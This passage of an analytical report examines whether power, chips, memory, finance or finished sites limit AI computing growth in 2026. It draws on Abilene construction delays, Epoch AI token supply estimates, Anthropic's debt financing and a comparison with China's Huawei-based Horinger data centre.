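| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Late May 2026 (Epoch AI); still not running in June (Cleanview) |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 2026 | Six delivered by 10 September; last two estimated for November |
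| Abilene expansion | 600 MW more for OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew in March 2026; Microsoft took over a 900 MW site next door |
| Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 1.5 GW, developed over 18 months from September 2025 | Milam: 1.2 GW in late 2028. Lordstown: at most 0.3 GW, no date |
| Whole programme | 10 GW by the end of 2028 | More than 9 GW by 2029 |

The delays at Abilene were a matter of months. The November estimate for its last two buildings is uncertain because in September Oracle, which owns the chips, gave no date for them. Epoch AI made the estimate by comparing how finished the two buildings looked in photographs with how the third building had looked seven months before it opened.

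A lack of power plants probably did not delay buildings 3 and 4. By March 2026 the gas plant on the site looked complete. Its permit was for 360 MW, and an existing substation could bring in another 200 MW from the grid, for a total of 560 MW. Four buildings need about 600 MW at full load with cooling, so there was little if any spare capacity. Cleanview also cites reporting that problems with power and cooling equipment had taken the site offline for days at a time during the winter.

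Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, which uses grid power, overtook Abilene although construction began at about the same time. Cleanview concludes that the first data centre to reach a gigawatt did so on grid power rather than on-site generation. Comparing two sites doesn't establish which method is generally faster, because companies generate their own power mainly where the grid would have been slow. But it shows that at least one buyer could still get a good grid connection in 2024.

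Generating power on site creates its own delays. Cleanview reports that New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for Stargate's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter in March 2026. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft had ordered 400 MW of ship engines but had repeatedly failed to get an air permit. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, puts its costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt before chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building with grid power. The turbines can explain only part of the difference, because even a full gigawatt of them, including spares, should cost around $4 billion.

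When OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, Microsoft quickly replaced it, which is some evidence of demand for powered sites. If chips or customers had been the main shortage, the developer might have struggled to find a replacement.

### Whether there is too little computing

Even if growth has followed a steady trend, the industry might have grown faster with more of some input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of computing with demand, using tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write.

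Its supply estimate covers about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up some 40 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The calculation asks how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, if all of them were switched on. A chip has to do the arithmetic and also fetch data from memory, and it can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets its speed:

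time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

To write one token for each user, a rack of 72 chips has to read the whole model from memory. The model takes up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so this takes about 0.87 milliseconds whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. The rack can therefore write more tokens per second by serving many users together. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic becomes the slower step once a rack has about 870 users, and adding more users no longer increases the number of tokens it writes per second.

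Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match 111 real tests, which lowered its estimates considerably. The new estimates were 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 tokens and 0.5 billion for 128,000. Long prompts matter because AI agents that write software reread large amounts of text.

Demand at current prices was between 0.2 billion and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. The ratio of demand to supply was therefore growing about 2.9-fold a year (10 ÷ 3.4). With prompts of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply in about five months on the highest demand estimate and in about three years on the lowest.

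That range is too wide to show when a shortage would begin. Epoch AI left out 60 percent of the world's computing, which makes supply look too small, and it does not know the size of the models people use today. Many of the tokens may come from small models that need far less computing than Kimi K2.6. The growth rates are more reliable than the levels, and they suggest that computing will become scarcer unless prices rise or models need less computing to run.

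Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Such a shortage of computing could come from too few chips, too little power or too few finished buildings. The token estimates cannot show which, because they are based on the assumption that every chip has power.

### Which input is shortest

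CSIS calls electricity the binding constraint, citing long waits for power in Northern Virginia and flat dependable generating capacity. This evidence suggests that electricity is hard to get, but it does not show that electricity is harder to get than chips.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks processors and memory, rather than electricity, will be the bottleneck by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. He thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year with gas plants, restarted reactors and grid upgrades. That would cover even the high end of what American data centres may add to peak demand. His estimate looks optimistic given how long GE Vernova's customers now wait for turbines, though he is also counting on many smaller sources.

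The processor shortage starts in manufacturing, where TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more. Super Data Science Podcast's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* describes Nvidia's Blackwell chips as sold out through mid-2026. TSMC must also package the chips, mounting the processor and its memory side by side on a densely wired base. In 2024, packaging and memory were the two main limits on chip production. There is less public evidence about how scarce packaging capacity is now.

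Memory has become the more prominent problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can feed data to a processor very quickly. Only three companies make it, and the podcast says demand has grown fivefold since 2023. One of the three, SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Costs also suggest a shortage, since memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Part of that increase is because each chip has more memory, so it overstates how much the price of memory has risen.

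**Finance.** Some people in the industry think money is the main limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. It made the claim when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that have to borrow a much larger share of what they spend than Amazon does. The claim may well be true for them.

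Financing does not seem to be the tighter limit for the leading laboratories, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly that much, with about $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power.

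The interest rates show that lenders were worried Anthropic might stop paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if that happens, and the largest part of that debt pays 5.75 percent. Another $4.5 billion, which has no such promise and gets repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. So investors were willing to lend without Broadcom's promise, but at a higher rate. A laboratory with plenty of customers can afford the extra 2.75 percentage points.

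The arrangement may be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom's exposure is up to $29 billion for slightly more than 1 GW, and its partners want the same platform to support over 20 GW through 2028. Backing all of that in the same way could mean promises of nearly $580 billion, though the exposure on early deals would shrink as Anthropic paid them off. The large cloud companies are also stretching their own finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Finance is therefore a plausible limit later in the decade, especially if AI revenue disappoints.

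**Buildings.** Anthropic's deals are also evidence that finished sites are scarce. Anthropic assembled 1.43 GW from five projects, none larger than 430 MW, and three of the developers (TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8) began as Bitcoin miners with large grid connections. Epoch AI explains that such sites are valuable for their power connections, permits and equipment rather than their land. Nadella described a shortage of finished sites at Microsoft too. Construction is seldom the slowest part of preparing a site. At Abilene, it took about 16 months to go from land clearing to opening the first building, much less than a new grid connection usually takes.

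One way to rank these inputs is to ask what would happen if one of them became plentiful. If power and finished sites were unlimited, companies could switch on the chips they have in storage, but they would soon run out because the factories already sell everything they make. Reports of sold-out processors and scarce memory suggest that this gain would be small. Amazon's expected rack deliveries in August 2026, for example, needed only about 250 to 330 MW. If chips were unlimited, cloud companies could fill their remaining powered space and put the rest in storage. That gain is harder to estimate because nobody publishes how much powered space is empty.

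This is only moderate evidence that chips and memory limit total world compute more tightly than electricity does in 2026, because customers who expect an electricity shortage in 2029 may already be ordering fewer chips.

### The forecast of 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined how large a single training run could be by 2030 given limits on power, chips, training data and the speed at which data moves between chips. It estimated that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch AI still thought that a run with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would probably be possible by then.

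Epoch AI's power estimate now looks low. It expected that by 2030 a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW, or a network of sites 2 to 45 GW. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling, so it passed 1 GW four years early. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should need about 2.7 GW in 2028. If the power of the largest campus grew only 1.5-fold a year after that, it would pass 5 GW around the end of 2029.

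Epoch AI expected chip supply to let one developer use the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s for a training run in 2030, with a central estimate of 100 million. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach 780 million by the end of 2029, and a run of 100 million would need an eighth of it. If it grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would reach only 130 million, and the same run would need three quarters of it. The chip forecast therefore depends heavily on whether memory makers can keep up.

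Neither range has proved wrong, since both were very wide. But the outlook for power has improved relative to the other limit since 2024, which weakens the case for ranking power as the tightest limit in 2030.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was gloomier, warning that most training might have to happen outside the United States unless the country added power faster. So far this has not happened. Nearly three quarters of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, and every record in Epoch AI's series belongs to an American site.

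### Several limits at once

Companies can give different answers about what limits them and all be right. Suppose one company has chips that need 1 GW but only 0.6 GW of power, while another has 1 GW of power but chips that need only 0.6 GW. Each can run 0.6 GW of chips, for a total of 1.2 GW, although together they own enough chips and power to run 1.6 GW. The first company's managers will say power is the bottleneck and the second's will say chips, but the pair is limited by how the chips and power are divided between them.

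Companies can relieve some compute shortages by trading capacity. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, describes how Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, made a deal in 2026 to use xAI's Colossus data centre. Because Colossus was already working, relieving Anthropic's shortage required no new power plant or chips.

A laboratory may also avoid a shortage because its cloud provider gives it new capacity before other customers. Suppose a cloud company has 4 GW of data centres, of which an AI laboratory uses 1 GW, and grid delays limit the company to adding 0.5 GW this year. If the laboratory's contract gives it all of the new capacity, its share grows to 1.5 GW, a 50 percent increase, and it notices no shortage. The other customers get no new capacity, and the company's total grows by only 12.5 percent.

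According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories still use a minority of the world's AI computing and can therefore grow faster than the total. A shortage would show up last in their figures, so the growth of the largest sites is weaker evidence against a shortage than it first appears.

The five leading AI developers cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips for long. At the end of 2025 they needed roughly 7 GW, out of 30 GW for all AI chips. If their needs tripled every year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and the world total grew 1.8-fold a year, they would need about two thirds of the total by the end of 2027 and more than all of it a year later. Well before then, their growth would have to slow to the pace at which the whole industry can add chips and power.

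The scarcest input can also change from month to month. A site may wait first for its substation, then for electricians, and then for racks. Over several years, the supplier slowest to expand sets the limit. Memory makers and turbine makers both have long order backlogs now, and what is scarce around 2029 will depend largely on which of them catches up first.

### China has the power but not the chips

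China is a test of whether abundant electricity is enough for frontier computing. It builds power plants much faster than the United States, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips and to the equipment for making them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The table compares it with Abilene, with computing capacity measured in H100 equivalents. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

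| | Abilene, Nov 2026 | Horinger, Nov 2026 | Horinger, early 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 170 MW | 351 MW |
| Computing | 1,019,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Computing per MW | about 1,240 | about 480 | about 400 |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | about $31,000 | about $79,000 | about $94,000 |

Horinger produces less than 40 percent as much computing per megawatt as Abilene. If electricity were the only limit, Huawei could make up for this with a site two and a half times as large, but doubling Horinger's power by 2028 is expected to raise its computing by only about three quarters.

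Huawei's main problem is that memory limits how many good chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The gap should narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times in 2026. Together, these differences give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its total would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

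More chips, on the other hand, would help China almost at once. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council wants the United States to keep its export controls, so it has reason to stress the effect, but the basic point is sound. Those chips would need about 5 GW, allowing 1.75 kW each, as for an H100. That is small compared with the hundreds of gigawatts of power plants China has been adding each year.

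Chips are therefore China's binding constraint, and its abundant electricity has not made up for the shortage. American companies can buy far more chips and need far more power to run them, so China's case does not show that the United States has enough electricity.
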